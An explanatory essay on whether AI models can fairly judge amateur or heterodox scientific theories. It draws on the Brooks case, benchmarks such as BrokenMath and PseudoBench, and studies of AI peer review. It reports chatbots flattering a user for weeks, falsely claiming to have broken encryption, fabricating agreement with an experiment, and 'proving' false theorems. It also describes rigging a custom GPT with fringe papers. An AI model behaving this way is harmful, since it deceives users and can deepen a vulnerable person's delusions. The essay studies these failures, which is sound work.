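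Eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Over 21 days and 300 hours of conversation, Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

The theory, which ChatGPT named Chronoarithmics, proposed that numbers "emerge" over time instead of staying fixed. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT falsely claimed to have used the theory to break the encryption that protects online payments. It had written some real programs but made little progress. It urged him to warn the authorities, so he wrote to security experts and to agencies such as the US National Security Agency. One mathematician at a federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that everyone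 else's silence showed how serious the findings were.

Hill and Freedman showed some of the material to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA. He acknowledged that a new way of thinking could solve problems of this kind, but the formulas and programs did not persuade him. He said the text kept "blurring precise technical math terminology with more informal interpretations of the same words".

Brooks eventually described the work to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, which conceded the point after a long exchange. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was delusional. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

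### Why the second model disagreed

Gemini gave Brooks the right answer because he told it the whole story in a single opening message, not simply because it was the better judge. Hill and Freedman gave excerpts of Brooks's conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and had each write the next reply. Both models encouraged him much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation.

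Long conversations cause trouble partly because of how companies train chatbots. People rate the replies and tend to prefer ones that praise them, so the model learns to agree and flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. An LLM also bases each reply on the conversation so far. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who read the transcript, compared this to improvised theatre, where actors build on what has already happened in the scene. By the second week, the conversation had become a story about a neglected genius, and advice to get some sleep would not have fitted it. ChatGPT can also carry information from one chat to the next, so starting a new chat doesn't necessarily remove the influence of earlier ones.

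Brooks could not judge the replies himself, and they looked rigorous, with technical terms and numbered lists. No calculation could contradict the statement that numbers emerge over time, but anybody could have tested the claim about encryption by encrypting a sentence and asking Brooks to read it. He would have known that day whether the claim was true.

Gemini did not find a mistake in the mathematics either, since Brooks had only described what the theory could do. A story in which an amateur and a chatbot break the world's encryption and design a levitation machine is almost certainly false. Gemini's answer reflected that, and would probably have been the same if the story had been true. A fresh model can give a sensible first estimate, which Brooks badly needed, but this case isn't evidence that it can assess a theory.

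Long conversations with chatbots have also led mathematicians to new proof strategies, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A startup founder named Somani gave ChatGPT a mathematical problem and had a full solution after 15 minutes, according to Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. He then had the proof formalised, and it held up. Unlike Brooks, Somani had a precise problem and a way to check the answer without relying on ChatGPT.

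### Asking a stranger's question

By September 2025 there were enough cases like Brooks's that someone wrote an online guide for people who think they have made a breakthrough with an LLM's help. The first step is to open a frontier model they have not discussed the idea with, preferably from a new account, and switch off its memory. They then attach a write-up and ask for a careful critical analysis, including how valid and novel the work is and whether the mathematics is correct. The prompt doesn't mention that the work is the user's own, because LLMs tend to reassure an author and be franker about a stranger's work.

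The guide also advises users to decide, before reading the answer, how much weight they will give it, because someone who has spent weeks on a theory will otherwise find a reason to ignore bad news. It warns them not to take the criticism back to the original chatbot, which would probably explain it away, and not to argue with the new one for long, because that conversation can go the same way.

The next step tests whether the theory claims anything definite. Unless the theory is pure mathematics, the user has to state a falsifiable hypothesis, record in advance what it predicts, and run an experiment. Only then should the user write a short summary and approach scientists. Several readers objected that much good science would fail this step. Darwin's theory, for instance, began as an explanation of facts that naturalists already knew. The guide's author largely agreed but kept the step,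 fearing that people fooled by a chatbot would assume any exception applied to them. That seems reasonable as advice to individuals, but not as a rule for rejecting papers.

There is little evidence that the prompt works. Its author tried it on one real case and then, when a reader asked, on three posts that an online forum had rejected. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both found serious faults in one post. They criticized another less severely, though it was full of jargon and the author also found it hard to judge. They treated the third as amateur philosophy. None of the posts contained a real discovery, so the trial could not show whether the models would wrongly reject one.

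Other readers got less reassuring results. One submitted their own essay, which they called crank-flavoured, arguing that ageing is largely the body's defence against cancer. Gemini praised it lavishly and judged it valid to a very large extent. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it seven out of ten for validity but two for novelty. The essay drew on real biology, so some of the praise may have been fair. Another reader submitted a long text that an AI had written from a mixture of sources. GPT-5 Pro ranked it above several well-known essays, but classed it as crankish when the reader asked for help filtering out spam from cranks. This suggests that the verdict depends heavily on how the question is worded.

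### False theorems offered as true

A proper test would give current models a large mixture of crank papers and sound ones, with the authors' names removed, and count how often the models accept crank papers and reject sound ones. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest substitutes come from mathematics, where researchers can take a true statement and make it false.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, altered 504 problems from that year's mathematical competitions so that each asked for a proof of something false. One original problem asks for every function on the very large integers that satisfies a certain equation, and the only one is the function that is always zero. The altered version asks for a proof that another solution exists. GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested, produced "proofs" of false statements 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1,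 the worst, did so 70.2% of the time.

GPT-5 accepted false mathematics more often when the problem was too hard for it. Among problems that called for a full proof, it accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not. This makes it less useful for judging supposed discoveries, because a claim at the edge of human knowledge is likely to be at or beyond the limit of the model's ability.

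*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) repeats the exercise with research mathematics. Its BrokenArXiv test contains 87 false statements made from the abstracts of recent papers, for instance by reversing an implication. A model passes if it recognises that a statement is false or says it cannot prove the statement. The table compares the results with the same models' scores on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad.

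| Model | False research statements it did not claim to prove | Olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on the olympiad, but it claimed to prove more than 60% of the false statements. The next version did much better, but an amateur who asked any of the other four models to prove a false conjecture would usually have received a bogus proof. Companies have released stronger models since, so these figures may soon be out of date.

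These tests may exaggerate how badly the same models would do as judges, because a request for a proof implies that the statement is true. *Beyond Benchmarks* also had models grade olympiad solutions. Human graders and GPT-5.4 both gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 47.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1% and Claude itself gave them 58.9%. So GPT-5.4 graded solutions accurately even though it would "prove" false statements on request. Olympiad problems are easier than research mathematics, but the contrast supports the guide's advice to ask for criticism instead of help.

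Outside mathematics, the closest test measures how readily AI will argue for a crank theory. *PseudoBench* (2026) took 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as designs for perpetual motion machines, from Wikipedia and a Chinese forum for amateur theorists. The researchers told seven AI research agents to write a complete paper supporting each claim. The agents hardly ever refused, and averaged 3.5 to 14 minutes per paper, depending on the system. The most resistant agent scored only 27.4 out of 100 for resistance. However, papers lost up to a third of the points for looking professional, so even a well-written refutation could not have scored above about 67.

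The agents stayed closest to the original claim in physics, engineering and earth science. They weakened or corrected claims more often in mathematics, where a calculation can expose a mistake, and in mysticism, which doesn't sound like science. *PseudoBench* reveals little about AI as a judge, because an agent can write a persuasive paper for a theory it would reject as a reviewer. It does show that a manuscript's professional appearance is no longer useful evidence. Crank papers used to be recognizable by their excessive capital letters and missing references, but an agent can now supply the structure, graphs and citations.

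Models can also overlook a physical impossibility when it is a premise of the request. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several LLMs to write up an invented discovery by the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. The signal supposedly came from a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two of the models pointed out that no neutron star can be much heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None mentioned that LIGO could not have detected such a pair because the signal's frequency would be too low. The test was informal, and the researchers had again asked for help with a paper rather than an assessment of it.

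### When the author is a physicist

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. The physicist Steve Hsu based a paper on an idea from GPT-5 and published it in *Physics Letters B*, an established journal. Jonathan Oppenheim, another physicist, read it and eventually concluded it was nonsense. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit, the critic of OpenAI's Yang–Mills announcement, quotes Oppenheim's warning about papers that "pass peer review because they look technically correct".

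One commenter on Woit's post makes a more specific charge, that the paper sets out to show one thing but uses a criterion for another. If so, the conclusion would not follow even if every line of algebra were right, much as a Lean proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. A reviewer who checked only the calculations would miss the error.

Another commenter thought "nonsense" was too harsh and not quite what Oppenheim had meant. She had found that GPT's physics had gone from useless to mostly correct within a year, although it still lacked originality and sometimes guessed at the mathematics. She hoped that once a machine could produce hundreds of theories about new particles and new versions of gravity, journals might stop publishing them. People in her field had been inventing such theories for decades with little evidence. Woit doubted this, because he thinks the field already has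 no working way to recognise worthless papers and more of them would overwhelm it.

This dispute concerns one paper, so it can't show how often such cases occur, and referees also miss plenty of mistakes that people make without AI. But an experienced author and a journal's reviewers had both approved the argument, and it took Oppenheim some time to see what he thought was wrong with it. An AI judge would therefore have to check whether the paper's criterion tests what its title describes, rather than simply trust professors and doubt amateurs.

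### Five right answers in 10,000

Correct theories from outsiders are so rare that a judge would have to be extremely accurate for most of the theories it accepts to be right. Suppose outsiders submit 10,000 theories, of which five are right, and an AI judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones, which is much better than any model managed on BrokenArXiv. The judge would accept about five right theories and 100 wrong ones, so less than 5% of the theories it accepted would be right.

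Making the judge more generous to right theories hardly helps, since it already accepts nearly all of them. It has to accept fewer wrong ones:

| Share of wrong theories accepted | Wrong theories accepted | Share of accepted theories that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 32% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 83% |

The judge must pass no more than about one wrong theory in 2,000 for an acceptance to be as likely right as wrong. GPT-5.5 produced purported proofs of 28% of the false statements on BrokenArXiv, a rate several hundred times too high. The comparison is a little unfair because most crank theories contain cruder mistakes than a theorem that a researcher has carefully altered.

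Showing that a judge met the standard would also take a large experiment. The judge would have to reject more than 6,000 wrong theories in a row before we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.05%. If it were tested on only three, the number of posts in the informal trial, and rejected them all, its error rate could still be above 60%.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure here. A program that rejects all 10,000 theories is 99.95% accurate, but it is useless because it never finds the five correct ones. The judge in the example is only about 99% accurate but far more valuable, because it narrows the list to about 105 theories that include nearly all the correct ones, and a few specialists could read that many. It would be a good filter but a terrible arbiter, since about 100 of the theories it accepts are wrong.

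The figure of five in 10,000 is a guess, and the actual share may be falling. If AI agents let people write ten times as many wrong theories while the number of right ones stays at five, the judge will pass about 1,000 wrong theories and specialists will have ten times as much to read. But AI may also help more amateurs find something true, as Somani did, especially in mathematics, where they can prove it formally.

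### Asking until the answer is yes

The example assumes that each author asks once. Suppose instead that everyone with a rejected theory asks again, up to 20 times, and that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. About 18% of the wrong theories, or some 1,800, would then be approved at some point. Since there are only five right theories, about one in 370 approved theories would be correct. With 50 attempts, roughly as many as Brooks's requests for a reality check, a wrong theory would have about a 40% chance of being approved at least once.

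Real attempts are not fully independent. A model might reject one theory every time and give mixed verdicts on another, so repeating the question would help less than these numbers suggest. But authors can also switch models, reword the prompt or remove the paragraph that drew the criticism. The reader who had a text ranked above famous essays got opposite verdicts just by changing the request. Honest authors revise their papers in the same way, so persistence is not a sign of bad faith. But anyone shown only the final approval won't know about the earlier rejections.

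Authors can also build an AI judge that agrees with them. Collins and colleagues made two such systems with an ordinary ChatGPT feature that lets users supply documents and instructions. They supplied ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, a website that hosts alternative theories, and told the model to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. One topic was the fine structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory predicts. The researchers asked whether a closed mathematical expression gives its value. Plain GPT-5.1 replied that no valid expression exists, and two physicists scored that answer seven and eight out of ten. The altered version offered several formulas, and both physicists gave it zero.

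Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the rest of the work took a few more hours, with no programming or retraining. A new user would not see the added papers or instructions, and Collins and colleagues expect the answers to convince non-specialists because they are fluent. But the unaltered model gave better answers. When someone asked it a direct question on a subject where amateurs have published many formulas, it gave the mainstream view.

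### A patient reader for outsiders

Outsiders have never had much chance of a careful reading. *The New Crank Assault on Scientists* (2025) says that academics who received hundreds of pages from a stranger almost always threw them away unread, so the stranger never found out what was wrong with the theory. Brooks wrote to many experts and got almost no replies. He said he wanted someone qualified to tell him whether the findings were real, and without such a person he kept asking ChatGPT.

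An AI judge could read every page within minutes, without knowing the author's name or employer if those were removed. It could point to the line where the units stop matching, or identify someone who tried the same idea in a 1950 paper. It could also ask what the theory predicts that existing theories do not, which is often the most useful question and one a busy professor won't write back to ask. Authors who got a specific objection on the first day might drop a bad idea before spending three weeks or their family's savings on it.

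A rejection from such a judge would also be far more reliable than an acceptance. In the illustration, the judge rejects about 9,895 wrong theories and, on average, 0.25 correct ones. A rejected theory is therefore almost certainly wrong, at least if the judge is as good with unfamiliar ideas as with familiar ones. People who have merely made a mistake will probably accept the rejection, but cranks will ask another model.

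The case against is that outsiders already have plenty of outlets. *The New Crank Assault on Scientists* argues that fringe ideas have too many, including thousands of journals and large audiences on social media, where some influencers accuse physicists of conspiring to suppress the truth. An AI's approval would give outsiders something new to cite. At present a scientist can answer that no expert supports the theory. If the author can produce a detailed, favourable review from a famous model, the scientist also has to explain what is wrong with the review, and an audience that distrusts scientists may prefer the review. A scientist who wants a model's assessment of the theory will learn more by asking one directly, with a neutral prompt and no earlier conversation, than by reading any approval the author encloses.

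## Would AI reject correct ideas because they are new?

A neutral prompt and a fresh conversation make a model less likely to flatter the author, but they don't change what it learned in training. LLMs learn from existing text, and most scientific text on any subject reflects what most experts believe. An AI judge may therefore mistake a correct theory that contradicts the experts for a crank theory.

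### Why a model might side with the majority

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that training pushes models toward expert opinion in two ways. Journals favour positive results and ideas that fit the prevailing theory, so a model trained on them learns "the consensus of the field as its prior", meaning its estimate before seeing new evidence. The human ratings that teach chatbots to flatter also push them toward familiar ideas, because raters tend to prefer those.

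Bisht and colleagues give the example of the materials scientist Dan Shechtman. In 1982 he found that a metal alloy scattered electrons in a pattern with five-fold symmetry, which no crystal with a regularly repeating structure can produce. Other scientists were hostile for years. The atoms turned out to have an order that never exactly repeats, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded his result, but this is a guess, since nobody built such a model.

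One reply is that the training text also contains methods and arguments, which a model can apply to a claim it has never seen. For example, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Bisht and colleagues accept that AI can work independently in mathematics, where a program can check the proof. They doubt it can do so in the natural sciences, where experiments are slow and people have to interpret the results.

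Another reply is that human experts have the same fault. King and Worthington cite a 1997 paper by Armstrong on human reviewers' resistance to unorthodox findings. Bisht and colleagues agree that individual scientists are biased, but they would compare an AI with science as a whole, where rivals try to replicate results and criticise them in public.

It is reasonable to start out doubtful about an unorthodox claim, since most such claims are wrong. Suppose a judge gives one a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and an experiment then produces a result that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability should rise to about 9%, and a second independent result of the same strength should raise it to about 91%. A judge that only repeats expert opinion will still reject the claim at that point, even though the evidence now favors it.

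Researchers could use this to find out which kind of judge a model is. They could write two versions of a paper with the same methods and equally good data, one with a result that fits expert opinion and one with a result that contradicts it, then add more evidence to each in steps. Either kind of judge should be more sceptical of the second version at first, so researchers would check whether the model comes to accept it as the evidence builds up.

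### Three claims that experts dismissed

From 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had drifted apart. By the mid-1920s his evidence included the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, rock formations that continue from one to the other, and fossils of the same small freshwater reptile on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, although continental rock is too light to sink into the denser rock beneath it. But Wegener attributed the drift to the Earth's rotation and the tides, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements suggesting that Greenland was moving west by metres a year, whereas continents move by centimetres a year.

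A judge limited to the literature of 1926 could have concluded that the continents had quite possibly been joined and that Wegener was wrong about what moved them. A judge who gave a single verdict on "continental drift" would have rejected both of Wegener's claims. Geologists found much stronger evidence in the 1950s and 1960s, when they learned to read the magnetism of old rocks. They found magnetic stripes on the sea floor that were symmetrical about the mid-ocean ridges, as they should be if new crust forms at a ridge and spreads outward. Most geologists changed their minds within a few years.

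In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two doctors in Perth, Australia, reported bacteria in the stomachs of patients with ulcers. Doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress, and many thought bacteria could not survive in the stomach. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 stomach samples had found none, probably because its stain shows these bacteria poorly. An AI judge that searched the literature in 1983 would have found that study and might well have counted it heavily against their report.

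In a 1984 paper in *The Lancet*, Marshall and Warren reported finding stomach bacteria in all 13 of their patients with duodenal ulcers. But the bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer. A fair verdict at that point was that the bacteria might cause ulcers and somebody should test antibiotics. In a trial that Marshall and others published in 1988, healed ulcers came back within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who had lost them. A judge who read that trial should have sided with Marshall and Warren, six years before an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics.

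In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Their evidence was mainly heat they could not explain chemically. Physicists pointed out that one watt of heat from the known fusion reaction would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give anyone standing beside the jar a lethal dose within the hour. Fleischmann and Pons had detected only a tiny fraction of that number. In March a reviewer could have called the claim very unlikely and asked for independent measurements of the heat and the neutrons. By the summer several leading laboratories had failed to reproduce the effect, and there was good reason to reject the claim.

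An AI that only repeated expert opinion would have rejected all three claims at first and been wrong about two. We can't infer much from this about how often experts are wrong, because people retell the stories of Wegener and Marshall and forget most of the heterodox claims that failed. As measurements improved, the evidence for drift and for the bacteria grew stronger, while the evidence for cold fusion weakened. Nobody could have predicted this from the first paper on each claim, so an AI judge would have to reconsider its verdicts as new results came in.

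### How AI reviewers treat novelty

King and Worthington list a failure to recognise or reward novelty among the known worries about AI reviewers, citing Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*. That study found something closer to the opposite. Shin and colleagues had eight LLMs review 676 papers that ICLR, the machine-learning conference, had rejected, and compared these reviews with the experts'. The LLMs often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised a lack of it, a criticism the experts made much more often. The models seem to have overestimated the papers' novelty. However, the sample had no accepted papers, so the study can't show whether the models would have undervalued a really original one. All eight models are also now out of date.

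*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on papers submitted to ICLR after the models' training had ended. The researchers kept only papers whose reviewers clearly agreed on how original the idea was, then asked the models which of two ideas was more novel. In some prompts they added that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without saying which. The added sentence gives no clue to the answer, but it could change a model's verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. It made one model more accurate and another less. Letting the models look up related papers or reason for longer helped little.

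The models also had trouble judging ideas generated by an LLM. Sternlicht and colleagues showed a computer science professor 25 pairs of ideas, each containing a highly rated human idea and one from an LLM. They had chosen pairs in which their strongest AI judge failed to prefer the human idea, and the professor preferred it every time. One professor's opinion isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that these models can mistake a fluent combination of known methods for something new.

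Better searching solves part of the problem, since it can show that somebody has already had an idea. *PRISM* (2026) checks whether earlier papers support reviewers' remarks about novelty, and most AI reviewers scored about as well as people. However, it warns against treating such scores as proof that an LLM can certify a paper as novel. A search that finds no earlier version of an idea doesn't prove that the idea is new.

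None of this settles whether AI rejects heterodox work, because a paper can be novel without contradicting anyone. The disruption index is a slightly better measure of heterodoxy. It is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on, which tends to happen when a new idea replaces an old one. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared this index with review scores from people and from nine open-weight LLMs. People tended to give slightly lower scores to more disruptive papers (a correlation of −0.09), and this tendency was more pronounced in gpt-oss-120b, one of the stronger models (−0.21).

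This is some evidence that AI reviewers share the human bias and may exaggerate it, but the effect is small. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. Most of the LLMs also gave slightly higher scores to papers that were more novel by a separate measure, based on unusual combinations of earlier knowledge, while people gave those papers slightly lower scores.

### Ignoring the result of one's own experiment

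A model that starts from expert opinion does little harm if it changes its answer when the evidence requires it. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a case in which ChatGPT didn't. A YouTuber asked it what happens if you hold a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. ChatGPT predicted the free end would drop. He then let go on live video and held the pen level with one hand, but ChatGPT claimed to have seen it "rotate exactly as expected".

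*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied the same fault systematically. The researchers gave AI agents tasks in eight areas of chemistry, materials science and related fields, such as working out which substances are dissolved in an unknown solution. An agent could run a test, look at the result and decide what to try next. The researchers ran agents based on three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) more than 25,000 times. According to Science News, they labelled what the agent was doing at each step in 619 of these runs.

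In 68% of the labelled runs, the agent did not use a result it had obtained. In 53% it made a claim it never tested, and it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. The problems persisted even when the researchers gave the agents nearly complete records of successful runs to build on.

The 26% is a share of all labelled runs, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing contradicted it, so the agents may have responded to contrary evidence more often than one time in four. Agents ignored results most often (82%) in tasks with a fixed procedure, where some results may not have needed a response, and less often (60%) in tasks that required them to test hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, labelled the runs. Companies have since released much stronger models.

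Even so, 60% is high for tasks that consist of learning from experiments. Bisht and colleagues note that people don't naturally look for evidence against their own ideas either, and scientists learn to do it over years of training. An AI judge with the agents' habits could have read the 1988 ulcer trial, summarised it correctly and still reached the same verdict as in 1983.

### Judges that don't know how it ended

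Researchers can't just ask a current model whether Wegener was right, because it has read what geologists discovered later. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this knowledge can matter. The researchers asked a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI which of two rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether, reinterpreted the theory of its day. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then disguised each episode by renaming everything in it, with or without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

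| Episode | Real names | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or the aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shechtman's quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names removed, the model did no better than guessing, except on relativity, where it could still recognise the famous formula. This suggests that it succeeded on quasicrystals because it knew Shechtman had won the argument. But its score also fell on the two invented episodes, which had no outcome for it to remember. Renaming everything may have hidden information that even a judge relying only on the evidence would need, so the test doesn't prove that the model can't reason about evidence.

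A cleaner method is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in early 2026 giving an AI everything known before 1911 to see whether it could produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt called Machina Mirabilis, and also suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, where they couldn't rely on remembering history.

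Hassabis's test requires a model to make a discovery, and judging one should be easier. Researchers could show the 1911 model Einstein's theory next to the one the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published at about the same time, with both names removed. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Only Einstein's theory gives the right shift, so a good judge could have preferred it before the eclipse of 1919 made it famous.

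Several groups have trained models on old text. GPT-1900 learned from text written before 1900, and *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. Later knowledge can still get into such models. According to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version's training data included some text from after 1900, so its developer also made a stricter version. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that GPT-1900 also learned to answer questions from examples that a modern LLM wrote.

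Examiners can also give away the answer through their choice of observations. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as radioactive decay, and it scored 0.58 on its developer's physics test. But people who know modern physics chose those observations. A physicist in 1900 faced many puzzling results, some of them mistakes, and did not know which ones would overturn the theory.

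*A Language Model from 1913* measured these models' knowledge of events before and after their cut-off dates. The chat version of talkie showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of later events, so little later information had leaked into it. However, under strict marking it recalled only 34.5% of the events from before its cut-off, and GPT-1900 only 5.6%. If a model this weak rejected Einstein's theory, we couldn't tell whether the rejection reflected expert opinion of the time or a failure to understand the physics.

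Asking a stronger modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't solve the problem, because imitating a period's style doesn't remove what the model learned from later texts. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 writes in the style of 1884, a program that dates texts usually places the result within four years of that date. But the model tends to caricature the period, for example by making female characters too pious.

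Recent science offers a compromise, because a strong model may have been trained before the newest results came out. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) had AI generate theories from what was known in June 2025, then checked their predictions against papers from the following six months. Researchers could test a model's verdicts in the same way, by recording what it concludes about today's disputed claims and waiting for them to be settled. The wait could be long, since doctors took about ten years to accept Marshall and Warren's conclusion and geologists took about fifty to accept Wegener's. None of the experiments described here has yet asked a capable model to judge a heterodox claim before anyone knew the answer.

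### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

The hostile experts of the 1920s disagreed with one another, and Wegener always had some defenders. AI models may differ less. In their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies 102 recent papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model ten times per paper for a new hypothesis that would extend it. They then compared the answers using a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. For the materials papers, two answers from the same model averaged 0.72, and two answers from different companies' models averaged 0.64.

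They also estimated how many distinct hypotheses a set of ten answers contained, and found that asking ten models instead of one added less than one. For the materials papers, ten answers from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and one answer from each of ten models amounted to 3.6. For the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

Some of this similarity may come from the instructions, which told the models to build on a gap or open question identified in the paper. Ten scientists with the same instructions might also have picked the same gap. The experiment also measured the models' ideas rather than their judgments of other work. But the similarity fits Kim and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms far more than human reviewers did. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues,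 2026) reports a similar pattern on a new physics test. When three models failed a question, they tended to choose the same wrong option, while students' mistakes were more spread out. Most of the models' failures came from misreading the test's pictures.

If reviewers share the same mistakes, authors may be unable to get a correct paper published by trying another journal. Suppose 1,000 correct but heterodox papers are each submitted to up to ten journals, one after another. Each journal uses one reviewer, who wrongly rejects 30% of such papers. If the reviewers err independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular paper is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so practically every paper gets published somewhere. If the reviewers are all copies of one model that gives the same verdict every time, all ten journals reject the same 300 papers.

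A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. The table shows a hypothetical case in which every reviewer accepts 5% of wrong papers, and 1,000 wrong papers are added to those under review.

| Ten reviewers | Correct papers each one rejects | Correct papers that all ten reject | Wrong papers that at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 0 | 401 |
| Independent but weaker | 50% | 1 | 401 |
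| Copies of one model | 30% | 300 | 50 |
| Copies of a better model | 10% | 100 | 50 |

If ten independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of rejecting a correct paper, all ten will reject only about one correct paper in 1,000. Ten copies of a model that wrongly rejects 10% of correct papers would all reject the same 100 in 1,000, because they make the same mistakes, even if nobody had set out to control what the model accepts. Revising the paper may not help. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated LLMs reviewing papers over several rounds, and some human-written papers kept getting low scores however often they were revised, although human evaluators considered them valuable.

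Human reviewers aren't independent either, since they study the same textbooks. In 1963 the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley worked out what the magnetic stripes on the sea floor meant, but two journals, including *Nature*, rejected his paper. A referee for one of them thought the idea was better suited to a cocktail party. A few months later, *Nature* published the same idea in a paper by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews. They had new survey data, so luck wasn't the only difference, but the same journal did consider the idea twice. A single fixed model that objected to the idea itself would probably have rejected both papers.

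As the last column of the table shows, independent reviewers let through eight times as many wrong papers, which is a serious problem when AI makes such papers easy to produce. But other scientists can test a wrong paper once it is published, as they did with cold fusion, whereas they may never hear of a correct paper that every journal rejects for the same reason.

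## How easily can AI reviewers be fooled?

An AI reviewer can also approve unsound work even when nobody is trying to deceive it. One test for this is to break the argument of a sound paper and see whether the review changes.

### Breaking a paper's argument

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) had an LLM edit 133 papers accepted at leading AI and language processing conferences so that each paper's evidence no longer supported its claims. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause or dropped a condition from a finding. Others weakened a result without changing the conclusion, or added a result that no experiment had produced. For example, the LLM inserted a claim of a 7% gain in accuracy into a paper that had reported a 5% gain.

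This produced 391 damaged versions. An LLM's review changes somewhat whenever the text changes, so Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with harmless edits, such as British spelling, small typing errors or a different layout. They compared the reviews of each version with the review of the original by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score.

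None of the automated reviewers treated the damaged versions significantly differently from the harmless ones on any measure. Five were general models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller DeepSeek model), and three were specialised systems (TreeReviewer, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer). Yet even the harmless edits changed the reviews a lot, with only 27–57% of points, depending on the reviewer, appearing both before and after the edits.

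Dycke and Gurevych also checked that their measures could detect a good reviewer. They took reviews of the original papers, added a comment about the damage and lowered the score, and all three measures registered the difference. But they did not test human reviewers, whose scores might not have changed either because of one exaggerated claim in a long paper. Three researchers who checked a sample of the edits thought that about 90% damaged the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed about individual edits.

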